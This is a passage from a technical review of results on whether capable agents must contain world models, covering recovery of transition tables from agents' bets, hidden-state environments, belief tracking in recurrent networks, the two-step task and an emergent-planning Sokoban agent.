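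In one respect, this agent is still much closer to having a world model than the tiger counter, whose rule fits a broad range of listening accuracies. The new agent's list contains the transition probabilities, rounded to the nearest tenth, and more tries would make the rounding finer. But the agent has no prediction readout or any other procedure that combines these numbers.

The best reply to the objection is that such a list covers only the researcher's test goals, whereas the theorem is about agents that can achieve every goal up to some depth. The number of possible goals grows exponentially with depth, so no agent could store an answer to each one. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a forum post, makes the same point about lookup tables generally. An infinite table could imitate an agent perfectly, but real machine-learning models have finite memory and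 training data. An agent that can achieve all these goals probably calculates its actions from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate.

This is a good reason to expect very general agents to use their models. But it depends on limits to memory and training that aren't part of the theorem, and the proof needs only the test goals, which the simple list can handle. Another forum post, *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, discusses a theorem that would answer the skeptic. Richens and colleagues' theorem is about behavior, but this one would show that a system that steers distant parts of the world very likely has an internal world model and a search process as part of its structure.

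Failure to recover an accurate model doesn't show that the agent lacks one, either. An agent might know the dynamics very well but plan badly, so that its choices reveal little of what it knows. Richens and colleagues suggest also applying the method to an agent that is assumed to have its own model and to act nearly optimally according to it. The procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this assumes that the agent has a model, which is what the skeptic doubts.

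The proof also covers only environments where the agent sees the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) aims to remove this restriction.

### One reward compared with many goals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an agent reveals about its environment if it has only one aim but pursues it perfectly. The agent again sees the state, and its reward depends only on the state. A researcher knows the reward but nothing about the transition probabilities, and so treats all transition tables as equally likely. The researcher then learns which policy is optimal.

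With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| policies that assign one fixed action to each state. Harwood and colleagues prove that almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy of this kind, as long as the reward isn't the same in every state. They also prove that each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. To see why, take an environment where policy 1 is optimal. In every state where policies 1 and 2 choose different actions, swap the effects of those two actions. Policy 2 now does exactly what policy 1 did before, so it is optimal in the new environment. This pairs each environment that favors policy 1 with one that favors policy 2. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of |A|^|S|, which amounts to

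log₂(|A|^|S|) = |S| log₂ |A| bits

For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 free transition probabilities, 19 for each of the 100 combinations of state and action, because the twentieth follows from the others. The policy therefore provides about one fortieth of a bit per probability. A policy that fixes one action per state cannot carry more than 46 bits, because that is enough to specify it completely. Harwood and colleagues found that the policy reaches this maximum, so everything in it is information about the environment.

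The result is consistent with the theorem about myopic agents, even though it holds for an agent that cares only about its reward at the next step, provided that it might start in any state. The 46 bits are about which action is best in each state, and they don't limit any single probability. For example, in the environment where all actions have the same effects, every policy is optimal whatever the probabilities, so observing an optimal policy can't rule out any value for them. This is true even with a longer time horizon.

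An agent's policy therefore reveals the dynamics because of the goals the agent achieves, not because the agent is optimal. Harwood and colleagues' agent is perfect, but its policy doesn't determine any of the 1,900 probabilities to within any margin. The policy of an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth 101 determines all of them to within 0.1.

Lu and colleagues show that this also holds for one transition at a time. They first prove that any suboptimal agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Shortfalls can compound with depth. For example, an agent that completes some task 90 percent as often as the best agent will complete seven independent repetitions only 48 percent as often. A guarantee that covers every goal up to a great depth is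 therefore unrealistic for most agents.

Instead, Lu and colleagues use goals whose best possible chance of success depends on only one transition probability. Good performance on these goals guarantees an accurate estimate of that probability, even if the agent fails at everything else. For example, an agent that is good at goals involving one door must encode how that door behaves, but it may have learned nothing about other doors. However, their procedure needs the true transition probability, or a reliable measurement of it, to certify that an estimate is accurate, so it is more useful for checking what an agent has learned than for discovering an unknown environment.

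The kind of goal matters as well as the number. If all actions had the same effects, every policy would be optimal for any reward that depends only on the state, so an agent's choices would not constrain any transition probability, even across a thousand such rewards. Letcher and colleagues can use ordinary rewards because they have the agent's numerical Q-values, not just its choices. Recovering the probabilities from choices alone requires goals like the either-or bets, where the agent's first action reveals how likely it takes a particular transition to be.

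## What the recovery results say when the state is hidden

In the bets that Richens and colleagues use, the agent can always see which state it is in. When the state is hidden, what a researcher can learn from the agent's choices depends on whether the agent's goals are defined in terms of hidden states or only observations.

### Goals that name hidden states

If the robot in the row of four squares has its sensors switched off, every square looks the same to it. EAST still works 90 percent of the time, and the researcher gives the robot the same either-or goal as before. The robot uses its first command to bet on whether EAST will take it from the first square to the second on at most k of ten tries or on more than k. A robot with working sensors would then walk back to the first square before each try, but this one can't tell when it is there.

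In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes proves that the robot's blindness makes no difference to the bet. After its first command, the blind robot can choose every move at random. Since every square is reachable from every other, random moves keep bringing it back to the first square, and half the time it goes EAST from there. Each of those tries succeeds with probability 0.9, however the robot got there. It is certain to complete ten tries eventually, so the number of successes follows the same binomial distribution as for a robot that can see. A blind robot can't do better than a sighted one, so betting on the more likely side and then moving at random is optimal. The researcher can therefore calculate the transition probability as before.

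The formal proof multiplies the probabilities of every state, observation and action in a run. If the actions ignore the observations, the observation probabilities sum to one and drop out. The remaining terms depend only on T and the random choice of actions.

Random moves are useful because an agent that follows a fixed rule can get stuck. In an example from Cifuentes, two states look alike, but the agent must take one action in the first and a different action in the second to reach a third state. An agent without memory that always takes the same action for a given observation never gets there, whereas one that moves at random always does eventually.

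But the guarantee is weaker if agents can choose randomly. An agent could toss a coin for its first command too. It would then win half the time whatever k was, which is at least half the best possible chance, and we would learn nothing from its choices. The theorem therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. With 50 tries and a true probability of 0.5, it bounds the error at 0.11 for a perfect agent and 0.18 for one with a failure rate of 0.4.

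Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets work for agents that see the state and don't randomize. The agent bets on either a run of successes or a run of failures. For example, the robot might bet either that EAST will work r times in a row or that it will fail on the first try. If EAST works with probability 0.9, a perfect robot bets on the run of successes up to r = 21 and on the single failure from r = 22. That switch places the probability between about 0.897 and 0.901, while the ten-try bets placed it only between 0.84 and 0.93.

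The blind robot is almost the reverse of the tiger counter, which tracks a belief without the dynamics. The robot's first commands for all the researcher's goals together contain the whole table T, but the robot never estimates where it is. It only has to remember that it has already placed its bet. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that results of this kind depend on changing the agent's task to recover the world model. The information is in how the agent responds to different tasks and need not be in its memory. If nobody told the agent its task, any such information would have to be in memory.

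This separation holds for the goals in the proof, but the theorem assumes an agent that does well on every goal up to a certain depth. Some of those goals reward keeping track. Suppose the blind robot starts in the third square and has to move to the second square immediately after it first arrives in the first. Moving at random succeeds half the time, because from the first square EAST takes the robot to the second with probability 0.9, and WEST, which sometimes moves it the opposite way, does so with probability 0.1. Going WEST twice and then EAST succeeds at least 73 percent of the time, but the robot has to count its steps. An agent that met the full assumption would therefore probably track something like a belief, though the recovery of T does not use it.

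Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and gives several reasons for caution. The robot can achieve a goal without knowing it, since only someone who sees the squares can count the tries. There is also no time limit, and random moves take about 80 steps to produce ten tries, while a robot that could see would need about 20. If speed mattered, moving at random might no longer be optimal, and the theorem might fail.

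The most important caution is that an optimal agent need not know the dynamics at all if its goals refer only to observations and actions and every state gives the same observation. The blind robot's success at such a goal would depend only on its own commands, so the same policy would be optimal for every possible T. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions a researcher could recover from goals about observations in less extreme environments.

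### Bets on observations

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses whether agents need anything like a belief state, which the classical theorem leaves open. Its goals are all about observations. When the state is hidden, the chance of winning a bet is an average over all the states the agent might be in, so the agent's choice no longer isolates a single transition probability. Nayebi therefore replaces transitions with tests.

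A *test* T consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set W of observation sequences. The test succeeds if the actions produce one of the sequences in W, and the probability that it succeeds after history h is p_T(h). In the tiger problem, one test is "listen twice and hear both sounds from the same side". In a *fair bet*, the agent reports whether it expects the test to succeed, the actions are then carried out, and the agent wins if it was right. The report doesn't affect the environment. The *predictive state* at h is the list of probabilities p_T(h) for some collection of tests.

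Nayebi measures regret the same way as the failure rate, but averages it over tests and histories. An agent with low average regret rarely bets the wrong way on fairly predictable tests. For example, suppose half of the tests have a probability of at least 0.75 or at most 0.25, and the agent's average regret is 2 percent. On those tests, the agent bets the wrong way at most 6 percent of the time. Nayebi concludes that the agent needs a "predictive world model", which the paper defines as any internal mechanism that can determine or approximate the tests' probabilities.

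However, a fair bet shows only whether a probability is above or below one half, and Nayebi's Proposition 1 proves that even a complete record of optimal fair bets can leave the predictive state unknown. The proof uses a world with four hidden states, which starts in one of two that look alike. If it starts in the first, which has probability r greater than one half, the agent will observe 0 forever, whatever it does. If it starts in the second, the agent will observe 1 forever. Every test then has probability 0, 1 − r, r or 1, and the best bet is on success if a run of only 0s would pass the test and on failure otherwise. An optimal agent therefore makes the same bets whether r is 0.6 or 0.99.

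The robot's bets were also choices between two alternatives, but they revealed the size of a probability because the robot could return to the first square and try again, which made it possible to bet on a count. In Nayebi's four-state world, everything is settled at the start and no attempt can be repeated.

Nayebi's solution is to offer the agent a choice between the test and an independent lottery with a known chance of winning, λ. A perfect agent chooses the test whenever p_T(h) is greater than λ. The researcher repeats the question for K evenly spaced values of λ and takes the fraction of times the agent chose the test as the estimate of p_T(h). Theorem 3 states that the average squared error of this estimate is at most

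2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

where δ̄ is the agent's average regret on these bets.

Take the test "listen once and hear a sound from the left" in the tiger problem, with ten lotteries whose chances are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A perfect agent would choose as follows:

| Lead at the time of the bet | Chance that the next sound is from the left | Fair bet | Lotteries the agent turns down | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
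| 2 to the left | 0.829 | Left | 8 | 0.8 |
| 1 to the left | 0.745 | Left | 7 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | Either | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 to the right | 0.255 | Right | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 to the right | 0.171 | Right | 2 | 0.2 |

The fair bet on this test doesn't distinguish a lead of one from a lead of two, but the lotteries do. With a perfect agent and ten lotteries, the estimate is never off by more than 0.05. Imperfect agents are less informative. At an average regret of only 1 percent, the bound allows a typical error of 0.15, and adding more lotteries hardly reduces it.

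Theorem 3 is about the agent's state. It recovers what the agent expects at a particular history, so the researcher has to ask again after every new observation. An agent could answer all the questions in the table by running the tiger counter and storing one number for each of its five counts. Those numbers would let it predict the next sound, but they don't show how its expectations should change after it hears that sound. That change comes from the counter's update rule, which the bets at a single history don't reveal.

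The name "predictive world model" is therefore generous, though there are reasons for it. The tests can prescribe actions that the agent would never choose, so an agent that settles them knows something about consequences that the original tiger counter does not. Some answers also contain information about the dynamics. For example, someone who knows the rules of the tiger problem can calculate from the 0.745 that listening is correct 85 percent of the time. An agent that could settle tests of every length, at every history, would have all the predictions it needs to plan for observable goals. But Theorem 3 covers only the particular tests and histories that the researcher asks about.

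### From predictions to an update rule

Nayebi's Theorem 4 recovers a rule that applies to every history. Choose d tests, called *core tests*, and let s(h) be the column of their probabilities at history h. For each action a and observation o, let s_ao(h) be the column of probabilities that a produces o and the core test then succeeds. The theorem assumes that these are linear functions of the core probabilities:

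s_ao(h) = B_ao s(h)

with the same matrix B_ao at every history. In any finite POMDP, some set of core tests has this property, because all these probabilities are linear in the belief state. The difficulty is that a complicated environment may need very many core tests.

The researcher picks d histories and places their core probabilities as the columns of a matrix S. The probabilities of the longer tests form a second matrix, Y. Since Y = B_ao S, the researcher can recover the rule as B_ao = Y S⁻¹ if S has an inverse.

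The tiger problem has two hidden states, so while the agent only listens, two core tests are enough. They can be "the next sound is from the left" and "the next sound is from the right". For the two histories, take one sound from the left and one sound from the right:

| Test | After one sound from the left | After one sound from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.745 | 0.255 |
| Right | 0.255 | 0.745 |
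| Left, then left | 0.6175 | 0.1275 |
| Left, then right | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |

The top two rows are S and the bottom two are Y. The matrix for hearing a sound from the left is then

B = [ 0.8725  −0.1275 ; 0.1275  0.1275 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. At a lead of two to the left, the core probabilities are 0.829 and 0.171. Multiplying them by B gives 0.701 and 0.128. These add up to 0.829, which is the chance of hearing a third sound from the left. Dividing by that total gives 0.846 and 0.154, the core probabilities at a lead of three. The researcher asked about neither history. B predicts the observation and also gives the new predictive state, so Theorem 4 is a result about dynamics.

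The example also shows why the theorem needs its extra assumptions. Only the longer tests show what the agent will expect after the next sound. If the two histories were left-right and right-left, both columns of S would be the same and S would have no inverse. When the columns are merely similar, small errors in the agent's answers become large errors in B. Linearity allows two histories to stand for all the others. The agent also has to settle bets about every action in each chosen history, including actions it would avoid. Nayebi expects these conditions to hold mainly in restricted settings that can be reset and have a limited set of workflows.

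Recovering a rule from an agent's answers doesn't show that the agent uses that rule in its calculations, whether the state is hidden or visible. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point about an earlier theorem on recovering causal models from behavior.

Nayebi also extends Richens and colleagues' theorem for visible states to average performance and random choices, and shows that a world model in the sense used here, even a perfect table T, doesn't always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a hidden coin toss determines the next state. In one world, the next state is 1 if the coin lands heads, whatever the agent does. In another, action 0 has the same effect, but action 1 leads to state 1 if the coin lands tails. Each action leads to state 1 half the time in both worlds, so T is the same. If the agent took action 0 and reached state 1,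 action 1 would also have led to state 1 in the first world, but not in the second.

A separate theorem is about memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation and leave the agent in the same memory state, but a test has a probability of at least 0.75 after one and at most 0.25 after the other. The agent has to bet the same way after both, so its average regret on the pair is at least one third. An agent with low regret must therefore have different memory states after such histories when the test calls for confident opposite bets. This result extends part of Wentworth's argument to imperfect agents.

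Nayebi applies this to agents whose circumstances switch between hidden regimes, and compares the memory variables that track the regimes to emotions. The theorem requires only that memory distinguish between regimes in which the best bets differ, not that it store probabilities or a way of updating them.

### What resets add

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, make situations repeatable by letting the environment reset. An agent that can see the state can try something again by returning to that state, but when the state is hidden, the agent must return to the same belief and may have no way to do so. After a reset, repeating the same actions will sometimes produce the same observations, which brings the agent back to the same belief.

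Resets would solve the problem in Nayebi's four-state world. The agent could bet on how many of ten fresh starts will lead to a run of 0s. If r is 0.9, a perfect agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 9, and if r is 0.7, it switches at k = 7. The repeated starts serve the same purpose as the lotteries. Lotteries work even for a situation that occurs only once, while with resets the bets can be about the environment alone.

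Goyal and Yadav prove that, with resets, any agent that is optimal on a sufficiently rich class of goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of the environment's *observation dynamics*, meaning how observations follow from histories and actions. The result is therefore about dynamics and not only about the agent's current state. It requires optimal performance, whereas Nayebi allows some regret. It also requires resets, which are easy to arrange in a game or a simulator but rarely possible elsewhere.

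Waiting for an exact history to recur can take a very long time. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem has heard ten sounds, six from the left and four from the right. That exact sequence will recur in about one of every 10,000 fresh starts. But any order of six and four gives the same belief, and about one in 48 starts produces one of these orders. Goyal and Yadav also accept histories whose beliefs are only close to the target. They show that this adds a small, bounded error and reduces the number of samples exponentially. The belief state is useful here because it determines which histories count as repetitions of the same situation, even if the agent being studied never calculates one.

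### Why the hidden tables can remain unknown

Neither Nayebi nor Goyal and Yadav recover T and Z. In general, nobody could recover them from behavior on observable goals, because different hidden tables can produce exactly the same observations. These tables sometimes differ only in the names of the states, but they can also differ in the probabilities.

Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, construct such a pair of worlds. Each has three hidden states, which can be called End, Near and Far. The agent has three actions:

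- SENSE leaves the state alone and shows 1 if the agent is at End and 0 otherwise.
- RESET shows the same signal and then takes the agent to End.
- FLOAT always shows 0 and moves the agent at random.

The two worlds differ only in where FLOAT leads. With the states of the second world renamed to make the comparison easier, the probabilities are:

| FLOAT from | World A: to End | World A: to Near | World A: to Far | World B: to End | World B: to Near | World B: to Far |
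|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.526 | 0.074 |
| Near | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.475 | 0.126 | 0.399 |
| Far | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.526 | 0.474 |

If the agent starts at End, every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities of observations in both worlds. For example, the chance that SENSE shows 1 is 0.41 after two FLOATs and 0.314 after three. The worlds match because being at Near in World B has the same observable consequences as having a 95 percent chance of being at Near in World A and a 5 percent chance of being at Far. Under that mixture, the chance of floating to End is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475.

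A single policy can therefore be optimal for every observable goal in both worlds, and no set of bets on observations can show whether the chance of floating from Near to End is 0.5 or 0.475. Lotteries and resets don't help, because the agent should give the same answers in both worlds.

If goals named hidden states, a perfect agent would act differently in the two worlds. For example, if it had to bet on how often FLOAT would take it from Near to End in 100 tries, it would switch bets at k = 50 in World A and at 47 or 48 in World B. Cifuentes can recover T from this switching point. But the agent could not have learned where to switch from these observations alone, since they are equally likely in both worlds. Someone would have to build in the answer or provide feedback based on the hidden state, such as a reward for reaching Near. That feedback would be a further observation, and it would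 differ between the two worlds. Cifuentes' theorem therefore assumes a competence that some agents could not acquire through their own sensors.

In other environments, observations do determine the hidden tables, except for the names of the states. Shaw and colleagues show that this holds when every state has its own pattern of observations under actions with invertible transition matrices, given some conditions on exploration and on the rank of the data. The tiger problem qualifies because listening leaves the tiger where it is, and the probability of each sound depends on the tiger's side. The eigenvalues of the matrix B are 0.85 and 0.15, which are the probabilities of hearing a sound from the left when the tiger is on the left and on the right, respectively. A researcher can therefore recover the hidden table Z from predictions about sounds. This method can't separate Near and Far in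 Worlds A and B, because they give the same observations under every action.

Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, study how much data such a recovery takes. Suppose the observation and transition tables both have full rank, and exploration covers every action and state. Then the errors in a model that fits n observations nearly as well as the true one shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n. When there are more hidden states than possible observations, the researcher has to use sequences of observations to tell the states apart. Without a further condition on how well past observations distinguish the states, the data required can grow exponentially with the number of states.

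Not knowing the hidden tables does no harm when the goals are observable, but can matter when they aren't. Shaw and colleagues tested planners that had to reach the middle of a simulated hallway using very noisy observations. Being in the middle gave the same mixture of observations as being equally likely to be anywhere in the hallway. A planner rewarded for those observations made unnecessary resets. When the researchers instead attached the reward to the hidden middle state in a learned model, the planner behaved correctly once it had enough data to estimate the transitions. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether near-optimal learning in POMDPs that never end requires accurate hidden tables in general.

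One response is to stop treating the hidden states as fundamental. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) instead groups histories by what they predict. Worlds A and B are then the same environment, and there is nothing to recover beyond a complete set of predictions and update rules. But a state defined this way may not correspond to anything a person would recognize, such as a location. *Math for AI safety* raises the question of whether two models that make identical predictions must have internal variables that can be translated into each other. The variables for Worlds A and B can be translated through the 95 percent mixture, but the translation doesn't preserve how certain the agent is.

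The belief state therefore also depends on the choice of hidden states. Suppose an agent starts at End, uses FLOAT once, and then SENSE shows 0. The probability that it is at Near is 0.83 if it calculates with World A's table and 0.88 if it uses World B's. Both tables give the same probability, 0.417, that another FLOAT will take it to End, and they also give the same predictions for every later observation. A researcher who wants to compare a network's memory with the correct belief state has to choose one of these descriptions first.

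## What recurrent agents trained without a model turn out to learn

Researchers who compare a network's memory with the correct belief usually build the environment themselves, which settles the choice of hidden states and lets them compute the belief at every step. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) uses this approach to test whether recurrent networks that learn only from reward come to track beliefs.

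### Memories that carry beliefs

In one environment, an agent walks down a corridor to a crossroads, where a treasure lies either up or down. A sign at the start shows which, and the agent never sees it again. The agent receives a reward of 4 for reaching the treasure and -0.1 for bumping into a wall. The network reads the history step by step and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network only to make these values accurate.

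The researchers estimated the *mutual information* between the network's internal state m and the belief b, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. They trained a second network, f, to give high scores to pairs (m, b) from the same moment and low scores to pairs drawn independently. For any f,

I(m; b) ≥ E_same[f(m, b)] − log E_independent[exp f(m, b)]

so the best f they can find gives an estimate from below.

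A corridor of 50 steps has 102 combinations of position and treasure location, so the memory could share at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits with the belief. Mutual information and reward rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82, and the best networks reached about 6.5 bits. No network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

That is more than the task seems to need. An agent that can recognize the crossroads has to remember only one bit, the direction on the sign. The network probably encodes the extra information because it is learning Q-values. With the discount of 0.98, an optimal agent's expected reward rises from about 1.5 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the crossroads, so the network can't get its Q-values right without tracking the agent's position. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that Q-values generally require a richer summary of the history than the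 best policy does.

The pattern also held when the agent was uncertain of its state. In one version of the maze, the agent moved in a random direction 30 percent of the time. In another environment, it climbed a mountain guided only by noisy readings of its altitude, in some cases without knowing which way it was facing. The correlations between reward and mutual information were lower, at 0.5 to 0.6, but still clear.

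The researchers then added hidden variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, along with noisy readings of them. As training went on, the memory held more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. So reward training preserves only the part of the belief that bears on reward.

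Mutual information between a network's memory and the belief doesn't depend on how the network encodes the belief, so it is a reasonable measure of whether memory separates different beliefs. But a memory that stored the entire history would get the highest possible score, so the measure can't show that a network has compressed the history into a belief.

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023), Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones. They simulated an experiment in which mice smell an odor and receive a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, the drink fails to arrive in 10 percent of trials, so a mouse that has waited two seconds can't be sure whether the drink is still coming. With time divided into 200-millisecond steps, the task has 25 hidden states. The networks had 50 units and learned only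 to predict discounted future reward.

In the version where the drink always came, a linear map from the networks' activity to the correct belief explained 61 percent of the belief's variance, up from 38 percent before training. In the other version, it explained 67 percent, up from 41 percent. Learning to estimate a single number, the value, therefore made the networks' activity more closely resemble a belief over 25 states.

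A network with only two units also learned the values accurately, although its memory matched the belief much less well. A network can therefore learn accurate values without a memory from which the belief can be read linearly. Hennig and colleagues also trained only the value readout of random networks. With suitable starting weights, these networks estimated value nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and the researchers could decode beliefs from them too. Mikulik and colleagues had the same problem with their untrained networks.

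The trained networks differed from the random ones in how their memory changed over time. The belief should return to its waiting state 14 steps after an odor, once the latest possible moment for a drink has passed, and about 10 steps after a drink. Every trained network took longer to settle after an odor than after a drink, while the best of the random networks took about 200 steps in both cases. This difference is better evidence of belief tracking than a successful decoder is, because it concerns the network's update rule. It doesn't show whether the networks learned the consequences of actions, since nothing the simulated mouse does affects what happens.

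Later work, including Kuo and colleagues' experiments with bandits and tiger problems, has extended these results to agents that act and has begun to explain them. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a very simple memory can hold a belief. In the tiger problem, each sound shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, so a memory that only adds up its inputs can represent the belief exactly. Zhao and colleagues construct a linear filter that does the same for any hidden state that moves deterministically. This construction doesn't work if the state moves at random, because the update then has to add probabilities from several old states, and the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms. For states that move almost deterministically, they construct a second filter that identifies the current state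 with almost no error. These constructions show that such networks can represent beliefs, but they don't show that training on reward will make them do so.

Some engineers prefer not to rely on training to produce a belief state. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a recurrent agent whose policy reads a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty from memory. This design gives the belief a fixed place in the network, but the equations alone don't guarantee that the stored values will match the correct probabilities.

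### What a summary can predict

An agent's memory can be good enough to predict rewards but not events. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) arranges such memories in a hierarchy. Let z be the agent's summary of its history.

- An *observation-predictive* summary determines, for each action, the expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation. The agent can also update it from the old summary, the action and the new observation.
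- A *self-predictive* summary determines, for each action, the expected reward and the probabilities of the next summary.
- A *value-sufficient* summary (Ni and colleagues call it Q*-irrelevant) determines the optimal Q-value of each action.

The ability to update matters in the first definition. In the corridor with the treasure, an agent that has forgotten the sign can still predict perfectly that it will see more corridor. Its memory becomes inadequate only at the crossroads, where no update can recover the forgotten information.

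Every observation-predictive summary is self-predictive. Given z and an action, one can work out the probability of each observation, apply the update rule to see which summary it leads to, and add up the probabilities of the observations that lead to the same one:

P(z' | z, a) = Σ_{o : u(z, a, o) = z'} P(o | z, a)

Every self-predictive summary z is also value-sufficient. The proof is the same backward argument used in the classical theorem about beliefs, with z in place of the belief.

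The reverse implications fail. Suppose the tiger's room has a lamp that switches on and off at alternate steps, independently of the tiger. If the agent can count past two, the lead of one side over the other predicts the expected reward and the next lead, so it is self-predictive. But an agent that remembers only the lead can't predict whether the lamp will be on next, even though the history determines it. The drifting variables in Lambrechts and colleagues' experiment were similarly irrelevant to the task, though noisier than the lamp, and the networks gradually lost information about them.

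For the second failure, suppose an agent holds either a voucher that will be worth 1 tomorrow or a lottery ticket that will be worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. It can sell either today for 0.90. Without discounting, keeping has an expected value of 1 and selling a value of 0.90 in both cases, so an agent that remembers only these two numbers will act optimally. Tomorrow it will see what it has and update its memory, but today it can't predict from these numbers whether it will have exactly 1 or will have either 10 or nothing.

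Ni and colleagues add an even weaker kind of summary, which determines only the best action. The agent's memory in the three-pull bandit game is an example.

They place recurrent agents trained without a model at the value-sufficient level, because an agent with accurate values meets that condition and nothing in its training asks for more. A particular network may still carry more, as many of those in the experiments above did. Adding one prediction task is enough to move an agent up a level. If it has accurate Q-values and can also predict its own next summary, the expected reward follows from

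R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ Σ_{z'} P(z' | z, a) max_{a'} Q(z', a')

and the summary is self-predictive without any separate training on reward prediction.

Even the highest level requires only that some function from the summary to the next observation's probabilities exist. The agent need not have that function. A tiger counter whose count can go above two meets the definition, although it has no prediction readout. The ordering therefore ranks memories by what someone with the right tables could predict from them.

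Li and colleagues cite evidence from Wijmans and colleagues (2023) that navigation agents trained without a model develop something like a neural map. Li and colleagues consider this map close to their own state-based definition of a world model. Such a map may support predictions about movement, but the agent needs more than the map to make them.

### A belief and a habit that look like a plan

Psychologists and neuroscientists often use the *two-step task* to try to tell from behavior alone whether a person or animal is planning. On each trial, the subject chooses action A or B. A usually leads to state a and B to state b, but sometimes the reverse happens. The subject then receives a reward with a probability that depends on the state and changes over time.

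The revealing trials are those where the subject chooses A, happens to land in b and gets a reward. A subject that repeats whatever choice was rewarded will choose A again. A planner will switch to B, because b now seems the better place to be and B usually leads there. Many researchers have taken such switching as a sign of planning with a model.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that an agent can switch in this way without planning. They used a simplified task in which each action leads to its usual state 80 percent of the time. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. Their "latent-state" agent holds a belief about which state is currently the good one and updates it by Bayes' rule. If it starts out undecided, a reward in b raises its probability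 that b is the good state from 0.5 to 0.8. It then follows a fixed habit of choosing A if a is probably good and B if b is.

This agent switches to B on the revealing trials, just as a planner does, but it never calculates where an action will lead. Its belief update uses only the reward probabilities and an estimate of how often the states swap, not the 80 percent chance that A leads to a. Its only information about what A and B do is in the habit, which contains no probabilities.

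The agent loses no reward by relying on the habit in this task. The planner earned a reward on 64.9 percent of trials and the latent-state agent did about as well, while an agent that simply reinforced rewarded actions managed 59.4 percent. Akam and colleagues could tell the planner and the latent-state agent apart by fitting models to their choices, but they had 100,000 simulated trials for each, whereas human subjects in the original version do about 200. Akam and colleagues still doubt that most people in those experiments were using such a habit, because the experimenters had explained the task's structure to them and because the habit would take a lot of practice to learn.

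They also partly agree with those who regard belief updating as a kind of model. The latent-state agent doesn't meet their definition of model-based learning, which requires predicting the next state from the chosen action. But they call its representation "a form of world model" because it lets the agent approximate the results of planning without simulating the future. The label is reasonable, because the belief encodes a real regularity in how rewards move between the states, though it leaves out the effects of the agent's own actions.

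Akam and colleagues suggested changing those effects. Suppose that A suddenly starts leading mostly to b, and B to a. Before the change, an agent that was correctly certain that b was the good state earned a reward 68 percent of the time by choosing B (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If it keeps choosing B, it now earns a reward 32 percent of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. Its belief is still correct, because rewards in b still show that b is good. A planner that notices the new transitions can keep the same belief and choose A.

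Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, built a version of the task for mice in which the transitions reverse from time to time. Seventeen mice completed about 230,000 trials. They adjusted to reversals of the transitions somewhat faster than to changes in the rewards, but an agent that reinforces rewarded actions also adjusts eventually, without planning. Better evidence of planning is that the mice were more likely to repeat a choice if it had led to its usual state, whether or not they got a reward. In simulations, a planner that keeps updating its estimates of the transitions showed this tendency clearly, and an agent without a model hardly did.

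The model that best fitted the mice's behavior combined planning with reinforcement. The mice behaved very differently when the transitions stayed fixed, which suggests that the fixed version of the task encourages other strategies. The same researchers recorded activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, that predicted which state an action would lead to, which a latent-state agent does not need to predict.

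### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Some networks trained without a model seem to work out the consequences of their actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid with walls. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent is a type of recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has the same grid layout as the board, and it performs three rounds of internal computation before each move. It learned from reward over 250 million steps, with no training to predict the board.

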